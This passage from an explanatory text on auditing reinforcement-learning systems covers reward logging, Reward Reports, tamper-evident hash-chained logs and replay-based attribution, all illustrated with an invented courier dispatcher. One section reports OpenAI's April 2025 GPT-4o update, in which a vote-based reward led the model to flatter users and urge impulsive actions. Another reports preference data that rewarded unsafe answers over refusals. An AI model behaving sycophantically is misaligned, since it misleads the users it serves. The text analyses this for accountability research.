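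Such a change also creates a discontinuity in the reward curve. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are fully correct, the other half are completely wrong, and the bracket equals 0.30 in every episode (invented figures). The average reward is 0.80 under the old formula and 0.61 under the new one, although the agent's behaviour is the same. If the log includes the components and the reward version, an analyst can recompute the rewards under both formulas and separate the effect of the new formula from any change in behaviour.

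Verma also recommends plotting the reward against measures it should not affect, such as answer length, repeated keywords and the gap between a reward model's scores and human judgements. The courier platform could plot its reward against the longest wait of any courier each evening, which its reward does not include.

### Recording why the reward changed

A version number tells an investigator that the reward changed between two dates. The reason is usually in a meeting note or an engineer's memory. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that keeps such reasons together and that the operator updates for as long as the system runs. It has six sections:

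| Section | Main contents |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when the reward applies, whom to contact |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, known failures |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, what explanations they get, how they can contest a decision |
| Implementation | How the designers built and scaled the reward, how they measure its parts, how data reaches training |
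| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and how far their results apply to real use |
| Maintenance | When to review the report, what triggers an early review, the change log |

The change log records when the operator updated the system, what prompted the update and what the operator learned in light of earlier reports. Gilbert and colleagues regard the log as the main difference from other documents about AI systems, such as model cards, which describe a model at one point in time. A review can start on a schedule or because of an event, such as a measure crossing a safety threshold or a demand for an audit from a group of affected people with the power to require one.

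"Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" includes a worked example on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Users could give each message a thumbs up or thumbs down, and a thumbs down opened a list of complaints, such as "Rude or Inappropriate". Meta planned to use this feedback to change the training data, after a classifier had picked out users who seemed to be acting in bad faith. Some votes could therefore be logged but never used to train the model.

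The completed report is most useful where it exposes gaps. Gilbert and colleagues found no retraining schedule and no account of how Meta would weigh users' votes against labels from paid workers. They left blank the field on how Meta measured the reward and the observations. They noted under recourse that users could do little more than vote down individual messages and comment on them. Although Meta's team helped them, readers of the report still could not work out how a particular vote would affect the chatbot.

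A Reward Report describes a design, whereas an event log describes individual decisions. In the courier example, the change log might record that on 3 May the platform cut the weight on earnings from 0.3 to 0.2 because customers had complained about slow deliveries. The event log would show that order 7731 earned 0.49 under version 7. An investigator would need the event log to see how any courier fared, and the change log to learn that somebody chose to give couriers' pay less weight. If both logs use the same version numbers, the investigator can compare the offers that courier B received before and after 3 May. The comparison would not prove that the new weight caused a difference, since the season or the number of couriers may also have changed.

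It is unclear how widely companies have used the Reward Report format since 2022, and the project's team page gives no information about adoption. A Reward Report also depends on its writer's candour, since an operator can describe a goal in general terms while the code rewards something narrower. Reviewers can check for this by comparing the report with the logged reward components.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

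OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is an unusually public example of a change in feedback. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

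OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one of the signals used to teach its models, but didn't say that their role had changed. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, disclosed that the update had added a reward signal based on those votes. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

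Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but small shifts can add up. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.04 towards the flattering answer. The frank answer still scores 0.06 higher after any one change, but 0.02 lower after all three. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and published no measurement of what each change contributed.

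Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared tests, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable numbers. OpenAI's user trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which the new reward also used, so those numbers were not fully independent of the reward. If users vote for flattery, a trial that counts votes will tend to favour a flattering model.

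Users could see the flattery but not the new reward signal, its weight relative to the others, the results of the separate tests or the testers' doubts. OpenAI had not announced the update proactively, and it later admitted that its release notes lacked enough information about the changes. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called the first explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the second as much more detailed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose reaction appears in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, noted that this was the first time the company had added a reward based on those votes, and called using such data risky.

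Even the second explanation contains no weights, component scores or examples of votes that favoured flattery. An outside investigator can use it to decide what to request from OpenAI, but not to test the company's diagnosis. With a record of each signal's score, OpenAI's engineers could look for answers that the combined reward ranked higher than the primary signal did. They would still have to read those answers to recognise the pattern as sycophancy.

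### What a set of human judgements rewards

Users follow no written rule when they give a thumbs-up, and paid raters' instructions do not fully determine their preferences. An analyst therefore has to examine the judgements themselves to find out what they encourage. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this for datasets in which people chose the better of two answers, without deciding in advance which qualities to look for.

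Their method has three steps. First, they turn both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtract one from the other. They use these differences to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active features. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. Second, they give a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and it writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applies the description to 300 more pairs, and they keep the feature only if the labels correlate significantly with its values.

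The third step brings in people's choices. For each feature, the team fits

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

where *z* measures how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and *ℓ* is the difference in their word counts. A positive β means that people tended to choose answers with the feature, after allowing for length. The term α is a constant, and γ captures the effect of length.

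The first two steps don't use anyone's choices, so they show which preferences a dataset can measure. People can't express a preference between formal and casual answers if both answers are always formal. In two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The answers in PRISM came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to engage. The answers in Community Alignment came from one model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and differed more in content. A feedback record that includes the annotators' instructions but not the source of the answers would miss this difference.

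Across seven datasets, the features improved on guessing about two-thirds as much as a reward model did when predicting which answer people chose. Some annotators had also written explanations for their choices. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features. Written explanations are an imperfect standard, because people are not always good at describing why they prefer something.

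Some of the preferences favoured unsafe answers. On LMArena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In most of the strongest examples, one model correctly refused a toxic request and voters chose the other model's unsafe answer. Preferences also differed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who mixes such datasets needs to record which one each judgement came from.

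Movva and colleagues then tested whether the refusal feature mattered for training. They reversed the votes in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where it was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent, and other results did not change significantly. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because they changed specific judgements and measured the effect. However, they did not show how a chatbot trained with the new reward model would behave.

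A feature's description can also mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to be chosen, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability seemed irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these choices might still penalise the topic where it is relevant. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, so the method reveals little about how raters judge accuracy.

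An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), prompts a language model to derive written principles from the same kind of data. Movva and colleagues report that their method finds more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, and that the earlier method missed the dislike of refusals in the LMArena data. *From Weights to Words* (2026) addresses the related task of expressing a preference model's inferences in natural language and editing them.

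Averages across a dataset can hide disagreement between raters. Annotators in the Community Alignment dataset preferred bullet points to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. They could estimate this because the dataset has an identifier for each annotator. If the courier platform used customer ratings in its reward, it would need a similar pseudonymous identifier for each customer to tell a widespread complaint from the habits of a few harsh raters.

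## What makes a log trustworthy

The decision and feedback records for order 7731 can help courier B only if they still contain what the software wrote on Friday evening. The platform keeps both records and may have reasons to alter them. If it sends the regulator a spreadsheet, the regulator cannot tell from the rows alone whether anyone has changed them.

### A debugging log and an audit record

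An audit record has to convince somebody who does not trust its author. Engineers, by contrast, write debugging logs for their own use, so they can drop a field to save space or correct a wrong value without harm. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that monitoring tools for AI agents also assume that the people who write the log are the people who read it. These tools help an operator find faults, but they are unsuitable for a dispute in which the operator has an incentive to alter the record. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) similarly treats auditing as producing evidence for auditors, regulators and incident responders.

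*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) lists five things an auditor needs to establish: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. The paper calls the last of these *evidence integrity* and treats it as the foundation, because an auditor cannot use a silently altered record to establish the other four. It also shows that one missing field can make a policy impossible to check, no matter how many events the log contains.

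The claim under audit has to be precise as well. If the platform states that no courier waits more than thirty minutes for an offer, Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, would want four things fixed before anyone opens the log: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor can then find that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

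One exception contradicts a claim about every courier. But courier B is complaining that an offer never came. For a missing item like this, Zhao requires the record that should contain it to be complete for the period. The log is therefore evidence against the platform only if an offer to B would certainly have appeared in it.

### Chaining the entries

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same data always gives the same code, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same code. A *hash chain* uses this to tie each log entry to the one before it. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, write the rule as

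$$h_i = H(c_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here *c*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function, and the double bar means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of the previous hash.

Suppose someone at the platform changes 40 minutes to 4 in the second of these entries to make B's wait look shorter. The entries and hashes are invented, and real hashes are much longer.

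| Entry | Original content | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18:41, order 7730: offer to C | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 18:42, order 7731: offer to A; B idle 40 minutes | 91b0 | 2fd4 |
| 3 | 18:43, order 7732: hold | e05a | 6b83 |

Editing the text of entry 2 changes the correct hash for entry 3, even though the content of entry 3 stays the same, because that hash is computed partly from the hash of entry 2. If the editor changes only the text, an auditor who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at entry 2. If the editor also replaces the hash of entry 2, the mismatch moves to entry 3. To hide the change, the editor has to recompute every hash from entry 2 to the end of the log.

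Somebody with full access to the log can easily alter a record and recompute the hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges that such a rewrite of its own audit chain can be detected only by comparison with a hash kept elsewhere. Liu tested a case that is easier to detect, changing a reward in the first record of a copied CartPole trace without updating the hashes. The checker rejected the copy at the first step.

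The software also has to write a given entry the same way every time. If one program lists the fields alphabetically and another does not, the same entry gets two hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a binary format that fixes the order of fields and the encoding of numbers. Liu ran into a related fault when the hash included an annotation that had no effect on training, so two runs with identical updates appeared to differ. The fix was to hash only the fields that matter.

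### Proving a single entry and anchoring the log

To check a chain, an auditor needs all its entries, but the platform may not want to show B everybody else's. A *Merkle tree* avoids this problem. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, level by level, until a single hash, the *root*, remains. To prove that an entry belongs under the root, the platform supplies the entry and one neighbouring hash from each level. Three hashes are enough for eight entries, and twenty for a million. B's adviser could check the entry for 18:42 without seeing any other entry.

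*Anchoring* means storing the root outside the company, with a regulator or timestamping service, or in a public append-only log or blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that a log under the operator's control may reveal tampering but still requires trust in the operator.

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype that groups events into batches, links each batch's root to the previous one, and publishes the result on a blockchain. In their tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. They consider a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party. A courier platform that already answers to a regulator could send the regulator a root every hour instead.

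With hourly roots, the platform could still rewrite up to an hour of entries before the next root fixed them. A regulator who holds only the root has proof that certain data existed but cannot read it, so the platform must have a separate duty to store and disclose the entries.

Nian and colleagues grade evidence integrity on four levels. At level 0 anybody with access can change entries undetected, at level 1 the log is append-only, at level 2 the entries form a hash chain, and at level 3 somebody signs them digitally. If the operator holds the signing key, however, the operator could rewrite a level 3 log and sign it again. Zhao's test for a claim that logs are tamper-proof is stricter here, requiring another party to hold the keys and a checkpoint of the chain.

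### What a valid chain leaves open

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including a false value. If the dispatcher's recorder had entered 4 minutes for B at 18:42, every later check would confirm that the entry was intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that their system cannot guarantee the truth of anything written after an attacker has taken over the machine. They also say that completeness is not one of its goals, since it can protect only the events that reach the recorder. If the software drops an offer before writing it, the next entry links to the previous one and the chain shows no gap.

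*An Audit Logic for Accountability* (Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, 2005) describes a system in which agents choose which of their actions to log, then use the logged actions as evidence when an authority demands a justification. Such an agent has good reason to log whatever would clear it and little reason to log anything else. Cederquist and colleagues note that an audit is more accurate when the authority can observe more for itself.

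The practical remedy is therefore to have a different system keep a second log. In Zhao's invented example, a company claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email went out, but the server that issues permissions has no record of a matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the company's claim, whatever the agent's log contains.

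For the dispatcher, the second record could come from the service that delivers offers to couriers' phones. An auditor would compare it with the decision records to find delivered offers that are missing from the log, and logged offers that were never delivered, which may have failed or been invented.

*HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent monitors at the points an agent must pass through to act, such as tool calls and messages to other agents. Each monitor numbers the events on its channel, so a missing number reveals a missing entry. This works only on monitored channels. If a supervisor offered courier A the job by phone, no number would be missing. A second record also doesn't help if its author cooperates in the deception. Roy and Singh admit that their system can't stop two parties from making a deal privately and having their agents produce an audit trail for it.

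### Running the logged steps again

Replay verification tests whether the logged steps could have happened as recorded. Investigators use a different kind of replay, which recomputes the learner, to trace a behaviour to the feedback that led to it.

Liu's checker resets a simulator with the logged *seed*, the number that determines its random choices. It then repeats each logged action and checks that the resulting state, reward and end-of-episode markers match the log exactly. Liu made about 1.1 million such checks on CartPole and 1.7 million on a second task, and all of them passed. An early version compared only summary statistics, which can match even when individual steps differ.

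An invented or altered entry would normally fail the replay test, but a forger could run the same simulator and log a perfect trace of a run unrelated to the training. Liu therefore treats a successful replay as proof that the environment can regenerate the record, not that the recorder was honest.

A courier platform can't replay Friday evening, because traffic and orders will be different and A may decline the job. With an agent that uses tools, repeating a logged payment would pay somebody twice, and repeating a search might return different results. The platform can repeat only the decision, by loading policy 31 and giving it the logged observation and seed. If the policy chooses A again, the recorded choice is consistent with the recorded inputs, but the auditor still doesn't know whether B had really been idle for 40 minutes.

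Even this limited check can fail on a different computer. Processors round their results, so the order of operations matters. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A different chip or software library may add the numbers inside a neural network in a different order and get slightly different probabilities. Suppose the dispatcher offers the job to A whenever a random number falls below A's probability of 0.70. If the random number was 0.69999999 and the second computer calculates a probability of 0.69999998, the job goes to B. This would be rare in a single decision but likely somewhere in a log of many millions. In a simulation, a small difference in one state also carries over into the next.

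Liu used one hardware and software configuration and states that replay on other hardware is untested. An operator who wants replay to work years later should record the hardware and library versions along with the policy version. The checker also needs a rule for separating rounding differences from real mismatches.

### Liu's six predicates

Liu's preprint of September 2026 shows that a trustworthy record may reveal little about the policy that produced it. The single-author study covers two toy tasks, so its figures do not carry over to a courier platform. It is useful mainly because it separately measures six properties, which Liu calls predicates, that people tend to group together as "auditability". Liu also published the code and full traces, so other researchers can repeat the checks.

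Liu trained eight networks on each of two tasks, CartPole and Acrobot, varying only the random seed. Each network trained for 300 episodes. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a pair of linked rods and loses a point for each step, so scores are negative, and the worst possible is −500.

Liu then turned the logs into simple rules. He split each measured quantity, such as the angle of the pole, into four ranges, which divides CartPole's states into 256 cells and Acrobot's into 4,096. An action became a rule for a cell if a network had taken it there at least eight times and in at least 70 per cent of its visits. Liu combined the rules of all eight networks into one *fused policy*, which follows the most consistent matching rule when rules conflict.

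| Predicate | Test | Result | What a pass does not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Recompute the hash chain and replay every step | Passed on both tasks | Why the policy acted as it did |
| Lossless coding | Compress the trace and restore it exactly | Passed on both tasks | That the compressed form explains the policy or saves space |
| Rule coverage | Count the fused policy's steps that match a rule | 98.3% on CartPole, 95.7% on Acrobot | That the rules are correct |
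| Behavioural agreement | Compare two networks' choices on fresh states | 51.4% on CartPole, not measured on Acrobot | That the networks share a common core |
| Composition quality | Measure the fused policy's return and how it decides | Mixed | That it settles conflicts in the best way |
| Value-model reliability | Test models that predict future rewards | Failed on both tasks | That a policy built on the predictions is sound |

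The clearest conflict is between the networks' rules and their behaviour. Liu measured the overlap between two sets of rules by dividing the number of rules they share by the number that appear in either set. The average overlap was 0.56 across all 28 pairs of networks on CartPole, but only 0.10 on Acrobot. The CartPole pair described earlier had an overlap of 0.58, and its two sets of rules gave the same action in all 77 cells that both covered. Yet on fresh states, the two networks chose the same push only 51.4 per cent of the time. Liu did not measure agreement on fresh states for any other pair.

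Liu suggests that the cells may be too coarse, so that two networks follow the same rule for a cell overall but disagree on most of the states inside it. Another possible reason is that the rules summarise actions from all of training, when the networks were still changing, while the agreement test used the finished networks. Either way, an auditor who found that two versions of the dispatcher followed similar rules could not conclude that both versions would treat courier B the same way.

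#### Sampled and greedy actions

Liu also reports an error in the study's own method. The original rules came from the training logs, in which the networks sampled their actions, but Liu tested policies greedily. On Acrobot, the fused policy did worse than one that chose at random among the matching rules. When Liu rebuilt the rules from greedy actions, the order reversed:

| Source of the rules | Most consistent rule | Random matching rule |
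|---|---|---|
| Sampled actions | −443.37 | −187.02 |
| Greedy actions | −141.77 | −234.26 |

The share of steps that matched a rule hardly changed, so better coverage does not explain the improvement. Liu attributes the original failure to the mismatch between sampled rules and greedy testing, but other results in the preprint only partly support this. When the test also used sampling, the sampled rules still scored −436.87, and the greedy rules scored −133.21 despite the new mismatch. The source of the rules clearly mattered on Acrobot, but matching it to the test seems to have mattered much less. On CartPole, the sampled rules scored slightly higher, at 205.96 against 191.41.

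The greedy rules also show why a good score does not establish that a set of rules describes a network faithfully. All eight Acrobot networks scored −500 when they acted greedily, while the fused policy meant to describe them did far better. On CartPole, four of the eight networks reached the maximum of 500, while the fused policy scored 205.96, though this still beat the 163.65 of the network with the best training record.

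An analyst reading the dispatcher's log can avoid a similar mistake by using the decision record's selection field to separate the policy's top choices from its random draws.

A recorder should also not change the system it records. Liu confirmed that networks trained with and without the rule recorder were identical. When Liu let the rules restrict the networks' actions during training, CartPole scores fell for five of the eight seeds and rose for three. On average, 68 per cent of the observations behind the final rules came from the restriction, so the log largely reflected the recorder's influence.

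### Speed, storage and sampling

Published measurements suggest that protecting a log is affordable, though they cover different operations:

| Source | Operation | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Record an event with full protection | 48 microseconds (median) | 512 bytes |
| Roy and Singh | Write a decision to an audit trail | 5.2 milliseconds | 340 bytes |
| Nian and colleagues | Check a tool call against policy and sign the record | 8.3 milliseconds (median) | Not given |

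The figure from Nian and colleagues includes a network round trip and a safety check, so it is a poor measure of the delay the hash chain adds. It comes from 1,000 consecutive tool calls, 99 per cent of which took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. This is short compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. The same tool blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls.

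"Auditable Agents" also reports 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects. Nian and colleagues treat these as indirect evidence that the projects are not ready for audits, but they did not measure the quality of the projects' logs. They acknowledge that all their evidence comes from tools they built and that they have not fully audited a deployed system.

DoorDash's volume at full rollout, 172.8 million rows a day or an average of 2,000 a second, can be used to estimate what logging requires at a large platform. If the prototype built by Bindschaedler and colleagues performed equally well at that scale, recording would take about a tenth of one processor's time and add 88 gigabytes a day. From 100 trial transactions on a test network, they calculated that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30. At DoorDash's volume, that would be about $4,000 a day. Batches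 of 100,000 would reduce the cost to about $4 a day, and each would take 50 seconds to fill. Storage also depends on format. Liu found that an easily readable layout made a trace about 1.8 times larger.

To save space, an operator may log only a sample of decisions. This is adequate for a regulator who wants monthly averages, but much less so for B. Suppose B was a candidate in twelve decisions during the forty minutes. A random 10 per cent sample would contain about one of them on average, and would have a 28 per cent chance of containing none. Sampling also makes omissions easier to hide, because a deleted entry looks like one that the software never selected.

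A platform could instead put the hash of every decision into the chain and keep the full content of only a sample. An auditor could then count the decisions and notice a missing one, but nobody could recover the discarded content from its hash. For individual complaints, it is better to keep every entry in full for a limited time, as far as privacy law allows, and then delete the content. *aiAuthZ* describes a chain that still verifies after the content is deleted, because its hashes cover a digest of the content rather than the stored content. The platform could then answer B's complaint if it came within that period, and could still prove afterwards that a decision took place at 18:42.

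## Which feedback taught the behaviour

If the log for order 7731 passes every check, an auditor knows that policy 31 gave courier A a probability of 0.70 and courier B 0.20, and that nobody has altered the entry. Courier B can still ask which feedback taught the policy this preference, for instance whether it came from poor speed scores from a few rainy weeks. *Attribution* means measuring how much particular training experiences contributed to a behaviour.

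The usual approach is to remove an experience and see what changes. Rege (2026) points out in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that the investigator must still choose what to remove, what happens to the data collected afterwards, and which outcome to measure. For courier B, an investigator might remove the speed scores from the rainy weeks and measure the probability of an offer to B at 18:42. Deciding what happens to the later data is harder, because the policy's choices helped produce them.

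### Replay and rerun

In a *replay*, the investigator recomputes the learner with some updates removed or changed, but keeps every later observation, action and reward as recorded. Replay verification repeats the logged steps only to check the record. In a *rerun*, the changed learner collects new data from the point of the change, so it may choose other actions and receive rewards that are not in the log. Researchers call a rerun *intervention* or *recollection*.

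A simple invented example shows how far the two can differ. A dispatch program can offer a job to the nearest courier (option A) or to the courier who has waited longest (option B). The reward is 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one. Deliveries are on time half the time under A and always under B, but the program isn't given these rates. It keeps one value for each option, starting at 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. For each job, it takes the option with the higher value, then replaces that value with the reward it received.

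In the first round, the learner tries A, gets a reward of 0 and lowers A's value to 0. In the second, it tries B, gets a reward of 1 and raises B's value to 1. It ends on B, with an expected reward of 1. The investigator wants to know how much the failure in the first round contributed to this result.

| Version | Second round | Final value of A | Final value of B | Final choice | Expected reward |
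|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | B earns 1 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |
| Replay without the first update | B earns 1, as logged | 0.9 | 1 | B | 1 |
| Rerun without the first update, A succeeds | A earns 1 | 1 | 0.5 | A | 0.5 |
| Rerun without the first update, A fails | A earns 0 | 0 | 0.5 | B | 1 |

The replay shows no effect from the first update, since the learner ends on B either way. In the rerun, A still has a value of 0.9 after the first round, so the learner tries A again. It then ends on A or B with equal probability, and its expected reward is 0.75. The first update therefore raised the expected reward by 0.25. The failure was useful because it led the learner to try B. A replay cannot measure this benefit because the trial of B is already in the log.

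A replay and a rerun agree, on average over possible futures, when the learner has no influence on later data. This is normal in supervised learning, where the dataset exists before training starts. It also applies to DoorDash's first round of data collection, which was fully random. An analyst could remove some of that round's rows and retrain on the rest, and this replay would show what a rerun of the round would show. In the second round, a learned policy made some of the choices. If that policy had learned from the first round, removing a first-round row could also have changed the data recorded in the second.

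### What the log can settle

To make the difference precise, Rege gives every update a weight. The normal weight is 1, and a weight of 0 cancels the update's effect on the learner but leaves the event in the history. The *influence* of an update is the rate at which the final outcome changes as its weight rises slightly above 1. For a rerun, it has two parts:

$$I_{\text{rerun}}=\mathbb{E}[I_{\text{replay}}]+\sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F(c)$$

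Here *c* is a possible course of later events, *F*(*c*) is the outcome it leads to, and the dotted *Q*(*c*) is the rate at which the probability of *c* changes with the weight. The first part is the average replay influence over the futures the original learner might have met. The second part arises because the changed learner meets some futures more often and others less. In the greedy dispatcher's case, the whole effect of 0.25 comes from meeting a different future.

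Rege shows that an investigator may be unable to work out the rerun effect even if they know how likely every future was under the original learner and have replayed the changed learner through each one. The proof uses a learner with a single parameter, *θ*, which is 0 after a normal first update and −1 if that update is removed. In the second round, a coin lands on 1 with probability σ(*γθ*), where σ is the logistic function and *γ* describes how strongly the environment reacts to the learner. The coin's result is the final outcome.

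In the original run the parameter is 0, so the coin is fair for every value of *γ*, and every replay returns the logged result. Without the first update, the probability of a 1 stays at 0.50 if *γ* is 0, falls to 0.12 if *γ* is 2, and rises to 0.88 if *γ* is −2. The three environments produce identical logs and replays, although the first update had a different effect in each.

#### When known action probabilities are enough

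The log can determine the rerun effect if the learner influences the future only through its actions, and the investigator knows the probability of each action. New orders and rewards may depend on earlier events, including earlier offers, but not directly on the network's parameters. When the investigator compares how likely a future is for the changed and the original learner, everything then cancels except the action probabilities:

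$$\Lambda=\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi'_s(a_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_s(a_s\mid x_s)}$$

In this formula, *t* is the round with the changed update, *T* is the last round, π is the original policy and π′ is the policy the changed learner would have had after the same events. Multiplying each logged outcome by Λ gives the expected result of a rerun. This extends the inverse-propensity estimate from single decisions to the rest of the training run. The investigator also needs the exact update rule to compute π′, and enough data to evaluate the final policy.

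As with single decisions, the original learner must have had some chance of producing every future that the changed learner might produce. The greedy dispatcher fails this condition because it had no chance of choosing A in the second round once A's value had fallen to 0. The log therefore contains no evidence of what would have followed a second trial of A.

Suppose instead that the learner takes the lower-valued option one time in ten during training (again an invented case). After the first failure, the original learner chooses A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. Without the first update, these probabilities are reversed. Logged futures with A therefore get a weight of 9 and those with B a weight of 1/9. The expected final reward is 0.75 after a second trial of A and 1 after a trial of B, so the estimate for a rerun is

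$$0.1\times 9\times 0.75+0.9\times\tfrac{1}{9}\times 1=0.775$$

The original learner's expected reward is 0.975, so the first update was worth 0.20. A replay would still give 0.

This calculation averages over many training runs that share the same first failure. A delivery platform has usually trained its dispatcher only once, so it has one record of what followed that failure, with a weight of either 9 or 1/9. Rege's result therefore shows when the answer can in principle be recovered from the data, but an operator with a single training history could rarely estimate it well.

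The condition on parameters can also fail. Suppose the couriers' app shows a map of promising areas, which the platform computes from the dispatcher's network. Couriers ride towards those areas, so a different training update would change the map and therefore which couriers are free near the noodle shop, even with the same logged offers. Rege proves that when the learner affects situations or rewards in an unknown way like this, the log cannot determine the rerun effect, even if the investigator knows every action probability.

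#### When replay gets the direction wrong

A replay can make an update appear to have worked against an outcome that it helped to produce. In the main text, Rege illustrates this with a poor option that earns a reward of zero. This example is inconsistent with the paper's update rule, under which a reward of zero changes nothing. The proof in the appendix uses a successful first trial instead.

A learner chooses between option 1, which always gives a reward, and option 0, which nearly always does. It starts with a 0.25 probability of choosing option 1, tries it and gets a reward, and the update raises that probability to exactly 0.5. The update rule takes bigger steps after less likely choices, so that rare choices count for more. The outcome of interest is the probability of choosing option 1 after one more round.

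Suppose the first update had counted slightly more, leaving the probability of option 1 a little above 0.5. If the learner picks option 1 again, its next step towards that option is smaller, and with a large enough learning rate the probability ends slightly lower than it otherwise would. If the learner picks option 0, which is now less likely, its step away from option 1 is bigger, and the probability again ends lower. A replay includes only these effects, so the influence is negative. In a rerun, the higher probability also makes the learner more likely to pick option 1 in the second round, and this effect is much larger. With a second-round learning rate of 1.5 and a 99 per cent success rate for option 0, Rege's formulas give an influence of about −0.02 in the replay and +0.22 in the rerun.

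Such reversals need large steps. For a learner that chooses between two options and keeps both probabilities away from zero, Rege proves a limit on the gap between replay and rerun that shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the limit to a quarter. With a constant learning rate, however, the limit also grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds, so it is of little use for feedback from early in a long training run.

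As a middle course, the investigator can let the changed learner affect the data for a limited number of rounds, then return to the original pattern of data collection. Rege shows that the error is exactly the contribution of the rounds left out, which gives a way to judge methods that look only a few rounds ahead.

### Replaying a driving agent's mistakes

For a simple enough learner, an investigator can carry out a replay exactly. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, did this with a simulated car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their agent keeps a table with one value for each combination of situation and action, and takes the action with the highest value. It learns by *Q-learning*, which updates one entry at a time:

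$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The value of action *a* in situation *s* moves towards the reward *r* plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation *s*′. The step size α sets how far it moves. If the episode has ended, there is no next situation, so the value moves towards the reward alone.

For each update, the log records the situation, action, reward, next situation, step size and whether the episode ended. It also records the episode and step numbers, whether the learner or a rule-based teacher chose the action, and a label for any safety event, such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. Irfan and colleagues call the updates with these labels *bad experiences*. They replayed the log in three ways: with every update, without the bad experiences, and with the bad experiences but without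 their penalties. Replaying every update reproduced the trained table exactly.

The hardest task was a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The original agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 new starting positions, while the agent without bad experiences and the agent without penalties failed every time. On an easier loop without obstacles, the original agent succeeded 40 times, the one without bad experiences 27 times, and the one without penalties 9 times. Keeping a bad experience without its penalty can do more harm than removing it, because the agent still gets credit for the progress it made before the mistake. In three other training stages, the results differed by at most two starts out of 40.

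Part of the collapse on the hardest task may be due to the amount of data changed. The altered replays changed about 22 per cent of that stage's updates, and Irfan and colleagues did not test the effect of removing the same number of ordinary updates.

#### Explaining a single decision

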